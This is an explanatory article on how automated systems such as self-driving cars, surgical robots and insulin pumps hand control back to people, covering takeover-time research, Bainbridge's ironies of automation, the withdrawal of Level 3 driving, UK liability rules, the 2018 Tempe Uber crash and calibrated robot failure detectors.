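# Handing control back to people when autonomous vehicles and medical robots fail

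## What a handover of control is and why people find it hard

A handover of control is the transfer of a task from an automated system to a person. One happens when a self-driving car reaches roadworks that its software cannot handle and the person in the driver's seat has to steer. Others happen when an autopilot disconnects and the pilots fly by hand, when a surgical team abandons a robot and finishes the operation manually, or when an insulin pump stops adjusting its own dose and the patient has to do it. Seen from the person's side, the same event is a takeover. (Roboticists also speak of a handover when a robot arm passes an object to someone's hand, which is a separate subject.)

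Every automated system works only within the conditions its engineers designed it for, such as certain roads, weather, speeds or clinical situations, which they call its operational design domain. Outside those conditions, or after a fault, a person or another system, called the fallback, has to continue the task or end it safely. The fallback is very often a person. Psychologists have argued since the early 1980s that people are badly placed to do this job, for reasons that have little to do with carelessness.

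### One handover, step by step

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, describes the car handover as a sequence of events. Suppose a car is driving itself along a motorway while the person behind the wheel watches a film. Roadworks ahead have removed the lane markings the system needs, so the car has reached a system limit. The system issues a takeover request, a signal such as a sound, light or vibration that tells the person to drive, and may begin to slow the car at the same time. Some regulations call this signal a transition demand.

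The time budget is the time between the request and the moment when the system can no longer drive safely. At a steady 120 kilometres an hour, a car covers about 330 metres in a ten-second budget. In that time the person has to look up from the film, work out what is ahead, choose between braking and changing lane, and get their hands and feet to the controls.

Takeover time is the part of a handover that ends with the person's first deliberate control input. Researchers usually detect that input when the steering wheel turns more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal passes 10% of its travel. Stable control comes later, once the driver has steadied the car, so a driver can have a short takeover time and still take over badly. Liang and colleagues report that tight time budgets tend to make drivers respond fast and overreact.

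An international standard, ISO 21959, defines takeover time as the time from the request to "the start of manual driving", but researchers interpret that end point in two ways. Some end the measurement when the driver's hands return to the wheel or press a button. Others wait for the first conscious steering or braking. Liang and colleagues chose the conscious input because the time people need to reach the controls hardly changes from one situation to another, perhaps because reaching for them is largely a reflex. A driver can also be holding the wheel without knowing what to do. Published takeover times average from under one second to almost twenty, and comparing them requires knowing which definition each experiment used.

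### What sets off a handover, and who has to notice

In the roadworks example, the car is leaving its operating conditions. The system often has some warning of this, since a map can show the end of a motorway and sensors can detect thickening fog. It usually has less warning of a fault. If a camera fails, the system requests a takeover as soon as it detects the loss, and has to keep driving through the time budget with whatever equipment still works.

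A silent failure is one that the system does not detect. The car might follow an old lane marking towards a barrier while every indicator on the dashboard looks normal. The car issues no takeover request, so the sequence above never starts, and the person can step in only if they notice the problem unprompted.

The level of automation affects how much depends on the person noticing a problem. SAE International, an engineering body, sorts driving automation into numbered levels, three of which matter for handovers.

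| Level | Who drives | Who must notice a problem | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 | The system steers and controls speed while the driver supervises constantly | The driver | The driver, immediately |
| Level 3 | The system, within its operating conditions | The system, which then issues a takeover request | The fallback user, within the time budget |
| Level 4 | The system, within its operating conditions | The system | The system |

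The fallback user at Level 3 is a person in the vehicle who may do other things but must take over on request. A Level 4 system must reach a minimal risk condition without help, which is the safest stable state available to it, such as a car stopped off the road.

The consequences of a silent failure depend on the level of automation. At Level 2 the driver is supposed to catch it, so safety depends on how well people watch. At Level 3 the driver is allowed to look away, so nobody is responsible for noticing a problem the system has missed. A Level 4 car may have no one on board who could drive it. Most vehicles on the road today still need human oversight, according to *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026), so for now safety still depends heavily on drivers' attention.

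### The ironies of automation

The classic account of why this arrangement goes wrong is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which covers industrial process control, with some examples from flight decks. It describes a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and tries to design the operator out. No designer manages to automate everything, so the operator is left with the tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate. These can be an arbitrary collection, and the designer may have given little thought to helping the operator do them. The main ones are monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails.

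Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use. Experienced operators can change a plant's output smoothly with few adjustments, while novices overshoot and make the output swing around the target. An expert who has only been watching may perform like a novice. This is especially serious during a takeover, because something has probably gone wrong with the plant, and the operator needs to be more skilled and less busy than usual.

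A person taking over also needs a mental picture of what the process is doing, which takes time to build. Bainbridge observed that operators of manually run plants might come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to act quickly after a period of automatic control doesn't have that time and must decide with minimal information.

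Watching an automatic system is also hard. Laboratory work on vigilance found that even a highly motivated person can keep effective visual attention for only about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An automatic alarm can monitor the system instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators log the readings does not ensure they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Companies install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, but they still expect the operator to judge whether it is doing the job properly, and the operator cannot check the computer's decisions as fast as it makes them.

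Automation can also hide a developing failure. A controller that compensates for a slow fault keeps the readings normal until it can no longer compensate, and the operator has to take over at that point. A car that steers steadily as a tyre deflates would hide the problem from its driver in much the same way. She advised that automatic systems should fail obviously. She called it perhaps the final irony that the most successful systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training.

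Bainbridge still saw a role for human takeover, depending on how quickly a failure unfolds. If a process can safely run on for several minutes, a person can work out what is happening and shut it down. For faster failures, operators may be able to gain time with responses they have practised on a realistic simulator. A failure that unfolds within a few seconds needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she wrote, they should not build the plant. A ten-second handover on a motorway is close to this last group.

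Her premise about the unreliable operator has lasted, and *The ironies of human factors* (2025) describes it in the work of the specialists who try to help operators. Their training, procedures and interface designs tend to treat variation in human performance as a liability, yet few of these remedies would work if people did not adapt. That adaptability is also a reason to want a person as the fallback.

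*Ironies of Automation* presents an argument with little data of its own, and it concerns industrial plants whose condition takes far longer to understand than a stretch of road. Its reasoning seems to apply to driving, though the half-hour figures do not, and later experimenters have tried to measure the effects it predicts.

### Out of the loop

Situation awareness is a person's knowledge of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. People who watch a system perform a task instead of doing it themselves tend to lose some of that knowledge, and researchers call them "out of the loop".

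Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, studied the loss of situation awareness in a navigation task. Participants worked with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to reach a decision, until it failed. The experimenters varied how much control participants kept, and this greatly affected how much awareness they lost. Lower awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of the loss was a shift from active to passive processing, since people who only approve or observe a choice don't work through the information as they would if they had to make it themselves.

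Passivity is only part of the difficulty for drivers. In a driving-simulator experiment by Azimi and colleagues, each participant took over in front of either a pedestrian or a crashed vehicle, with no other task, while holding a conversation, or while doing a memory task. The type of hazard had the largest effect on how people handled the car, and their manoeuvres took longer and varied more with pedestrians than with crashed vehicles. The extra tasks had smaller effects, but talking and remembering are mild distractions compared with watching a film, so the result does not rule out distraction as a cause of poor takeovers. It does suggest that a driver who copes well with one takeover may cope badly with the next.

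### Whether more automation means a harder fall

If passive watching is the problem, each increase in automation should improve routine performance but worsen performance when the automation fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) call this the lumberjack effect in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. The main statistical support for the effect is a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that three of them published with another co-author in 2014.

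The experiments used different tasks and measures, so the analysts compared rankings. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions from manual to most automated and the results from worst to best, treating differences that were not statistically significant as ties. They then measured how well the two rankings agreed using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to +1, and averaged it across experiments. More automation went with better routine performance (+0.51, from 16 experiments) but worse performance when the automation failed and people had to do the task by hand (−0.34, from nine). Situation awareness also fell (−0.29, from 11), though less consistently, with five experiments finding a loss, four no effect and two a gain. The experiment by Endsley and Kiris was one of the clearer cases, at −0.84 for both awareness and performance after failure, and its participants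 did not report a lighter workload.

The trade-off was steepest where automation moved from analysing information to choosing the action. In the six experiments that compared systems on either side of that boundary, the correlation with routine performance rose to +0.68 and the correlation with performance after failure fell to −0.90. These large correlations rest on six experiments at most, so the evidence is thin. Still, Level 2 and Level 3 cars are well past that boundary, since they choose the steering and braking and also carry them out.

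Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study nuclear control rooms, doubt that any of this applies to skilled professionals. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), they pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. Where those four measured awareness or performance after failure, more automation did not worsen either.

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested licensed crews on realistic procedures in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator. The crews had varying degrees of computerised support for the procedures, including none. Situation awareness rose with automation, contrary to the prediction. Neither workload nor performance during a failure showed the expected effect.

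Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) describe similar results in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, which reviews four simulator studies from the nuclear industry. In one, automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no effect on awareness, workload or performance during failures, although most of the participants were engineers, not licensed operators, and worked alone. In another, automation took a plant from a cold start to half power, and researchers looked for crews who had fallen out of the loop but did not find the expected decline. A third undermined the idea of a scale of automation, because when they tried to score how automated six realistic scenarios were, they could justify almost any answer by their choice of formula.

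Wickens and colleagues replied that the 2020 experiment had not tested their claim. A valve in the plant failed, while the computerised procedures kept working. A working aid that helps crews manage faults could well improve their handling of a stuck valve. To measure awareness, the experimenters asked operators how important various readings were, which a well-trained person could answer without knowing the current readings. Only eight crews took part, few enough to miss a real difference, and the experiment did not measure routine performance for comparison with performance during failure. In their own ratings, operators also reported more out-of-the-loop difficulty as automation increased, which is consistent with the trade-off.

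The point about the valve is the most damaging, because it means the crews never had to take over from an automated system that had stopped working. The evidence on the other side is still limited, since it comes mostly from students on tasks they had just learned. Both groups could be right about their own data, because several differences could explain the disagreement. Licensed crews have years of knowledge about the plant, work together, and follow a procedure that keeps them engaged with the process even when software performs some of the steps.

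On each of these counts, a Level 3 driver looks more like the student in the laboratory than the reactor crew. The driver has probably had no training in failures, has no colleague to consult, may be attending to something else, and takes over because the automation itself is stopping. For ordinary drivers, it is therefore safer to assume that the trade-off applies. The case is less clear for pilots and surgical teams, who share the crews' training and teamwork but may also face automation that stops. Wickens and colleagues call the question open. An experiment could settle it by putting enough professional crews in a realistic simulator, making the automation itself fail, and measuring what they knew about the state of the system just before the failure.

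## Deciding whether a person should be the fallback

Designers can't wait for that experiment before choosing a fallback for each system they build. This choice comes before any decision about alarms or time budgets, because those matter only if a person will take over. Designers can settle most cases by answering three questions.

If the system can reach a safe state alone, a late or clumsy takeover need not hurt anyone. The system must be able to do this even after a fault, so a car designed to brake to a stop still needs working brakes, steering and electrical power. According to the trade publication WardsAuto, Mercedes-Benz mainly needs to add full backups of those three to turn its current driver-assistance system into a Level 3 one.

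*Is there time for a person to understand and act?* The person has to use part of the time budget to work out what is wrong, so Bainbridge trusted people to handle slow failures but not ones that unfold in seconds.

*Does the person have information or skill that the machine lacks?* A driver can follow a police officer's gestures or a hand-painted diversion sign that the software cannot interpret. If fog blocks the cameras' view, the driver may not see much better, in which case handing over control helps little. A person's skill counts only if they still have it when the machine fails.

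A system that can reach a safe state alone should do so by default. The person can then carry on with the task but is not responsible for preventing an accident. If there is no such state, a person can be the fallback only if they have enough time and knowledge to help. Otherwise the designer needs backup equipment that can keep the task going, or narrower operating conditions. If neither is possible, nobody should build the system, as Bainbridge advised for industrial plants. A person in a remote control room still needs enough time and knowledge.

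| System | Safe state it can reach alone | Time for a person | What the person adds | Sensible fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car on a motorway | Usually: it can stop, ideally off the road | Seconds | Judgement about unusual scenes, if they have been watching | The car itself, with the person free to continue the journey |
| Airliner | None in the air: it must keep flying until it lands | Often minutes at cruising height, seconds near the ground | Training, a colleague, radio contact | Backup equipment and two pilots |
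| Surgical robot | Partial: its arms can freeze, but the patient may still be bleeding | Seconds to many minutes, depending on the bleeding | Knowledge of the anatomy and the ability to operate by hand | A surgical team ready at the table |
| Insulin pump | Partial: it can pause or return to a preset dose, which is safe only for a while | Usually minutes to hours | Knowledge of meals and exercise, unless asleep or confused by low blood sugar | A preset dose first, then the patient or a carer |

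A frozen robot arm does no new damage, but it leaves a cut blood vessel untreated, so a designer has to define the safe state by the patient's condition. Stopping is also risky for a car in a live motorway lane, where another vehicle can hit it from behind. The answers to the three questions also change during a single journey or operation. A pilot who has minutes to diagnose a fault at cruising height may have only seconds on the final approach, so designers should ask them about each type of failure at each stage.

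### The withdrawal from Level 3

Level 3 driving makes a person the fallback in the case that has the least time in the table. Only two manufacturers were selling it in Germany at the start of 2026, and both were about to withdraw it from their flagship saloons.

Mercedes introduced its Drive Pilot system in 2022, and by the end of 2024 it could drive at up to 95 km/h on German motorways, according to Heise's *Autonomous Driving*. The American version worked only on certain highways in California and Nevada, at up to 40 mph in daylight and good weather, and required a subscription of $2,500 a year, according to Dnistran's *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*. Mercedes paused it in January 2026. BMW launched Personal Pilot L3 in March 2024 as a €6,000 option for motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h, but left it out of the revised 7 Series due in April 2026.

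Both companies gave commercial reasons. Heise reports that a BMW spokesperson cited limited customer benefit and a lack of demand. Mercedes told WardsAuto that it had reassessed American regulation, which varies by state, and the system's value to customers. Its spokesman, Tobias Mueller, said a much more beneficial system would follow within two or three years. Electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* adds that the technology needed costly lidar (laser sensors) and did not work at normal cruising speeds, though this is largely the outlet's own explanation. Stellantis, which shelved its AutoDrive programme in 2025, did cite cost, along with the difficulty of validation and limited consumer interest, according to S&P Global analysts.

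None of these explanations mentions drivers failing to take over. Another firm of analysts, TechInsights, makes that claim in *BMW's L3 Retreat* (2026). It agrees that the narrow operating conditions and the price hurt sales but adds that BMW's "underlying handover problem was managed rather than solved". S&P Global takes the opposite view, that the early systems worked technically but could not pay for themselves. Neither firm's public article includes data on takeovers, so the withdrawals are weak evidence for either view.

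Even a perfect safety record would have proved little about faster driving. In ten seconds, a car travelling at 60 km/h covers about 167 metres, half the distance it covers at 120 km/h, and in a traffic jam the vehicles behind it are already moving slowly. Restricting Level 3 to slow traffic therefore made handovers easier, but it also made the system hard to sell. A manufacturer that raises the maximum speed to attract buyers makes the handover harder, unless the car gets better at stopping by itself.

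The replacement products still depend on a person. BMW's Motorway Assistant, a Level 2 system, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h, and in the iX3 it comes in a package costing €1,450. S&P Global gives liability as a main reason for the shift to Level 2, where the driver remains responsible. These drivers should know more about the traffic than someone watching a film, but they still have to monitor the system, which people do badly. By July 2026, 70.5% of new passenger cars in China had Level 2 functions, according to an official quoted in Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026).

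### Who is still pursuing it

Carmakers are still developing Level 3 systems. Mercedes is working on a new version for speeds up to 81 mph (130 km/h). Volkswagen began testing on public roads in Hefei, China, in October 2026 and wants the technology ready by 2027, according to Xinhua's *Volkswagen begins Level 3 autonomous driving road tests in east China* (2026). The Chinese manufacturer Changan plans mass production in 2027, according to the full headline of Gasgoo's *Changan's Zhang Xiaoyu* (2026).

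China approved its first two Level 3 models in December 2025. One of them, BAIC's Arcfox Alpha S, has run in a pilot fleet since January on designated routes, including an airport expressway in Beijing. By mid-October the fleet had covered more than 150,000 km, roughly what a dozen private cars drive in a year. That is too little to show how often rare handovers go wrong. A second round of approvals is under way, and the government introduced mandatory safety standards for Level 3 and Level 4 in August, according to Global Times' *Volkswagen secures L3 testing permit as China-Germany auto innovation co-op grows* (2026).

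The law limits where cars that let drivers look away from the road can operate. The United Nations rule for these systems now allows speeds up to 130 km/h, but S&P Global found that only a few countries, such as Germany, Croatia and the Czech Republic, had written the change into national law. In the United States, only a few states, including California and Nevada, permit drivers to look away.

General Motors plans to launch an "eyes-off" motorway system on the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ. An industry analyst quoted in *From ‘hands-free’ to ‘eyes-off’* (St. John and Householder, 2026) expects a group of companies to launch similar systems around that year. GM's product chief, Sterling Anderson, rejects the Level 3 label, and the company intends to skip systems that need a person ready to take over. *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ* (Walford, 2026)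 relays his argument that the numbered levels look like a continuous scale, although there is a gap between systems that need a ready person and systems that do not.

Anderson's distinction is essentially the question about safe states. In 2025, GM reportedly still planned for a person to drive on exit ramps and complicated city streets, so the car would have handovers whatever GM calls it. The car is Level 3 and depends on its driver unless it can reliably stop somewhere safe when nobody responds, in which case a driver who is slow to take over would only miss an exit. GM's test vehicles carry backup steering, braking and power, which such a stop would need, but a buyer or regulator would also want evidence that the stop works at motorway speed.

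### Who answers for a failed handover

A designer who makes a person the fallback also gives that person some legal exposure. Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* defines this exposure for a "user-in-charge", a new role that closely matches the fallback user. The user-in-charge is in the vehicle and in a position to control it, but is not doing so because an authorised self-driving feature is engaged. This person is immune from offences arising from the way the car drives, but the immunity changes as a handover proceeds.

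| Stage | Does the person answer for driving offences? |
|---|---|
| The car is driving and has made no request | No |
| The car has made a request and the time allowed is still running | No |
| The person has taken over | Yes for their own driving, but not for the result of something the car did earlier, unless they then drove less well than a careful and competent driver could reasonably be expected to |
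| The time has run out and the person has not responded | Yes |
| The time has run out and the offence results from the car's failure to deal safely with the lack of response | No |

A silent failure falls in the top row, so the immunity continues. This fits the Act's definition of autonomous travel, in which nobody is monitoring the car with a view to immediate intervention. A company, the "authorised self-driving entity", is generally responsible for keeping the car up to the required standard. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* explains that the user-in-charge must still be licensed, sober, awake and in the driving seat. They lose the immunity if they tamper with the car to make it drive itself where it isn't authorised to.

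Compensation follows different rules, set by an earlier law from 2018. When an insured car causes a crash while driving itself, the insurer pays the victims, who may include the person in the driving seat. It can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. Victims do not have to wait for a court to decide whether the handover or the software was to blame.

The user-in-charge rules were not yet in force in June 2026, and the law firm CMS, in *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, expects full implementation in the second half of 2027. The Act already sets the legal consequence of failing to take control in time. It requires the time allowed to be long enough for a person to prepare and take control, but no one has yet set a minimum. The department has asked the public what the minimum should be, whether users need training, and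 what evidence exists that drivers can safely resume control. The draft safety principles in the UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026) do not cover the return of control to a person, which the government intends to address elsewhere in its rules.

The FIA, an international federation of motoring clubs, responded to two new United Nations regulations in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026). It holds that responsibility should not pass to the user while an automated system is performing the driving task. It also wants a clear definition of the fallback user that is the same across different sets of rules. Taken literally, the FIA's principle is stricter than the British Act. Under the Act, a driver who does not respond in time becomes responsible even if the car is still steering and braking itself, unless the car handles the situation unsafely. The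 FIA represents motorists, so its position is unsurprising, but the difference matters to anyone writing a manual or an insurance policy.

### The moral crumple zone

A broader worry is that people will blame the driver whatever the rules intend. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines several well-known accidents in automated systems and the press coverage that followed. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish argues that the nearest human operator in a highly automated system can protect the technology by absorbing the moral and legal blame, whether or not anyone intends this. The operator may have had little control over what happened. A newspaper column republished as Memex's *Moral crumple zones* applies the idea to the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, Air France pilots and the safety driver of an Uber test car.

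The Uber case also suggests an answer to Elish. After the car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company, much as her argument would predict. But federal investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone when she was supposed to be watching the road, and they also criticised Uber's safety management. The nearest person can deserve some of the blame, and a law that excused every fallback user would weaken the incentive to stay awake and respond. On this view, it is fair to hold people responsible for a duty they accepted and had a real chance of performing.

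This reply is persuasive only for systems that give the person that chance. A driver who ignores a clear request for no good reason has failed at a reasonable task, but one who gets three seconds to understand an unfamiliar hazard has not, even if the manual made the duty plain. The questions about time and knowledge therefore help to decide both whether the design is safe and whether blame is fair. The British Act is partly consistent with this reply, since it protects people during the time allowed and afterwards judges them by what a careful and competent driver could do in the circumstances. But if someone has not responded, the protection ends after a set time, which may be before they have understood the problem.

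Evidence is a further difficulty. A defendant who claims the immunity must prove that they were the user-in-charge and, in most cases, that the time allowed had not run out. If they claim instead that the car failed to deal safely with their lack of response, they need only produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and prosecutors must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. Either way, much of the evidence is likely to come from the car's records. Britain's law reform bodies have recommended that these include, at a minimum, the date, time and place of each takeover request, each collision, and each time the system switches on or off. Those entries could show that a driver responded late, but not whether the driver had enough time to understand the situation they had to deal with.

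## Detecting that the system is failing

Under the British Act, the time allowed starts when the car issues a request, which it can do only after detecting a problem. Late detection uses up time the person needed. If the system never detects the problem, the failure is silent and the person gets no request.

Engineers rely on five main methods of detection. They usually combine several, because each misses failures that another may catch.

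| Method | How it works | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware self-check | A component tests itself and reports faults, such as a dead camera or a drop in voltage | Software that misreads good data |
| Comparison of redundant sensors | Software compares measurements of the same thing from different sensors | Errors that the sensors share, and errors that arise later in the software |
| Check on operating conditions | The system compares its location, speed and weather with the permitted limits | Anything absent from the map or the list, such as new roadworks |
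| Independent runtime monitor | A separate system watches the road or the main system's behaviour, and can brake or raise an alarm | Hazards outside its own design |
| Estimate of uncertainty | The software scores its confidence in its own output, and a low score counts as a warning | Confident mistakes |

An insulin pump's self-check can detect a blocked tube, but it may well miss a glucose sensor that reads slightly too high but otherwise works normally. Failures are hardest to detect when every component works and the software still reaches the wrong conclusion. The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, began with such a failure.

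### The Tempe crash, second by second

A test car was driving itself at night at about 44 mph (71 km/h) when a woman walked a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's records to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash.

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
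| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (from lidar) | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and unknown object | Switching between moving along the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
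| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path, and too late to steer around; the software registers an emergency and holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | An alert sounds and the car plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | The safety driver takes the wheel |

The car's sensors detected the woman early enough, but the software had no provision for people crossing outside a crosswalk, so it never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her label, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not calculate that she was walking steadily towards the car's lane. The alert came 5.4 seconds after the first detection, when the car was less than four metres from her.

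The car had several of the defences in the first table. Its self-checks reported no sensor or system failure, and investigators found no mechanical defect. Radar and lidar classified the pedestrian differently, but the software resolved such conflicts with a priority rule and raised no alert. The check on operating conditions passed because the car was on a mapped route and Uber allowed testing at night.

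Volvo, which built the car, had fitted it with automatic emergency braking that could have served as an independent monitor, because it did not depend on Uber's software classifying the pedestrian correctly. The braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the companies thought the two sets of radar might interfere with each other and because the brakes had no way to rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the braking might have done less well on the night.

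Uber added the one-second delay, which it called "action suppression", because false alarms could have made the car brake or swerve violently. During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, while the safety driver was expected to intervene but received no alert. If a crash was still avoidable after the delay, the car would brake as hard as its limits allowed. If not, it would sound an alert and slow gradually instead of braking hard to soften the impact.

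About 19 minutes before the crash, the system signalled that it was disengaging, and the safety driver took control three seconds later. One response doesn't prove that she would have reacted as quickly to a pedestrian, but it suggests that an alert at the first sign that the system was failing might have helped. Uber later told investigators that its revised software would have identified the pedestrian and begun braking more than four seconds before impact, as Fortune (2019) reported, but the engineers already knew the details of the crash when they ran this test.

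### The price of false alarms

Uber's worry about false alarms was reasonable, even if its solution was not. Suppose that a car truly needs help once every 10,000 km. Its monitor catches 99% of those cases but also raises one false alarm every 1,000 km. Over 10,000 km, the driver can expect 0.99 real requests and 10 false ones, so the share of requests that are real is

0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 10) ≈ 9%.

The monitor misses very few emergencies, but about ten of every eleven requests it makes are unnecessary. Emergencies are so rare that false alarms outnumber them even when the monitor seldom raises one. The table shows the effect of changing one figure or both.

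| Real cases caught | False alarms | Share of requests that are real | Missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | One per 1,000 km | 9% | One per 1,000,000 km |
| 100% | One per 1,000 km | 9% | None |
| 99% | One per 10,000 km | 50% | One per 1,000,000 km |
| 90% | One per 10,000 km | 47% | One per 100,000 km |

Perfect detection barely changes the share, but cutting false alarms tenfold raises it to half. Achieving the results in the third row requires a better monitor. With the same monitor, a designer can usually reduce false alarms only by requiring stronger evidence before each request, which moves the results towards something like the last row, with ten times as many silent failures. Across a million cars that each drive themselves 15,000 km a year, that would mean 150,000 silent failures a year instead of 15,000.

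Someone who drove that distance with the original monitor would get about 16 requests a year, of which one or two would be real. People tend to respond more slowly to alarms that are usually false, or to ignore them, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. After taking over ten times for no visible reason, a driver may well finish reading a message before responding to the next request. Each false request also exposes the driver to the risks of a hurried handover.

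Drivers judge a takeover request by what they can see, so they may misjudge whether it was necessary. They can't see a failing sensor, so a necessary request can look like a false alarm. They may also find a request at roadworks sensible even though the car could have handled them. Trust therefore depends partly on whether drivers can tell what triggered the request.

Matching the response to the strength of the evidence can soften the trade-off. A car can ease off the accelerator on weak evidence, which does little harm if the evidence is wrong, and save the takeover request for stronger evidence. In Tempe, repeated changes of label could have been enough evidence to slow the car. This approach works only if slowing down gains more time than is lost waiting for stronger evidence.

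Designers also need to measure whether an alarm does any good. *RESCUE* (2026) evaluates robot monitors by restoring the robot to an earlier state and measuring whether the action triggered by the alarm helps it finish the task. A simple count of detections would treat the Tempe alert as correct because a crash was about to happen, but the alert was useless to the driver, who had only 0.2 seconds to respond.

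### Robots that calculate when to ask

Choosing a threshold by trial and error gives no guarantee of how often the system will fail. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit et al., 2023) instead proposed KnowNo, which uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's confidence scores into a set of answers with a known chance of including the right one.

KnowNo is a method for detecting when a robot should ask a person for help. The robot follows spoken or written instructions, and a language model plans its actions. If someone tells it to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there are two bowls on the counter, one of them metal, it should ask which one. The language model lists four possible actions, KnowNo adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each option a confidence score. Language models can give wrong answers high confidence scores, so KnowNo first calibrates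 the scores on 400 example situations in which the correct action is known.

For each of *N* examples, KnowNo calculates 1 − *f*, where *f* is the model's confidence in the correct action. A high value means the model did badly. KnowNo sorts the *N* values from lowest to highest and picks the one in position (*N* + 1)(1 − *ε*), rounded up, where *ε* is the failure rate the user will accept. With 400 examples and *ε* = 0.15, this is the 341st value, *q*. In a new situation, every action with a confidence of at least 1 − *q* goes into the prediction set. The robot acts if the set contains one action and asks for help otherwise.

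Suppose *q* is 0.8, so the cut-off is 0.2. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.50 and the metal bowl 0.35, both pass and the robot asks. If it gives them 0.90 and 0.05, only the plastic bowl passes and the robot goes ahead.

The set will contain the correct action at least 85% of the time, however poor the language model is, but a poor model produces larger sets, so the robot asks for help more often. In practice, Ren and colleagues make the setting slightly stricter so that the same examples can serve for many new situations. For tasks with several steps, they calibrate on the model's lowest confidence across the sequence, which extends the guarantee to the whole task. KnowNo needed 10–24% less human help than the methods they compared it with.

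The guarantee depends on new situations coming from the same distribution as the calibration examples, and on the person giving the right answer. It is reasonable to expect a right answer in a kitchen, where the robot can wait, but not from a driver with a few seconds to respond. Even if both assumptions hold, up to 15% of tasks may fail in this example. Some of these failures are silent because the set contains only one action, which is wrong, and the robot carries it out without asking.

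KnowNo has the robot ask for help before it acts, but an action can also go wrong halfway through. *SAFE* (2025) detects such failures in vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. Its detector learns from a model's internal activity during successful and failed attempts, and outputs a single score for the likelihood of failure, so that the robot can stop, backtrack or ask for help. It gave the best trade-off between accuracy and speed of detection among the methods tested, including on tasks outside its training data.

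Later detectors differ mainly in how they decide when to raise an alarm. *FailureSpot* (2026) uses a threshold that varies during a task, based on how the score normally changes in successful attempts. It also compares when each alarm was raised with when the failure began. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) keeps the threshold constant because some tasks vary too much in length for a varying one. It raises an alarm if either of two detectors does. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) is closer to KnowNo. It calibrates a second model that checks possible actions during the task and can indicate that none is suitable.

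A threshold based on successful attempts limits false alarms but gives no guarantee about how many failures the detector will miss. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) explains that a user who chooses 5% can expect false alarms in at most 5% of new successful attempts. When failures are rare, even this rate can produce more false alarms than real ones. If one attempt in 100 fails and the detector catches every failure, a 5% false-alarm rate produces about five false alarms for each real one.

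Calibration can be very effective when new situations resemble those used for calibration. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) describes a method that predicts where people near a robot will move, so that the robot can keep clear of them. In simulated trials, the calibrated predictions kept the chance of a dangerous failure below one in a million per hour of operation, while a version that assumed prediction errors followed a bell curve did not.

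### Unfamiliar situations

Driving often presents situations unlike earlier ones, and developers cannot calibrate a failure detector on a task they have not yet encountered. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a review, notes that it is also less plausible to assume new situations will resemble earlier ones when one action affects the next.

Failure detectors can perform much worse on new tasks than on familiar ones. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) tested whether a detector could identify the type of failure as well as raise an alarm. On a real robot, one version was right 54.3% of the time on familiar tasks but only 21.7% on new ones, where guessing would score 20%. Two other versions did worse than guessing on the new tasks. The detector's performance fell less in simulation, so a drop this large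 is not inevitable. A takeover request that gives the wrong reason could mislead the person taking over.

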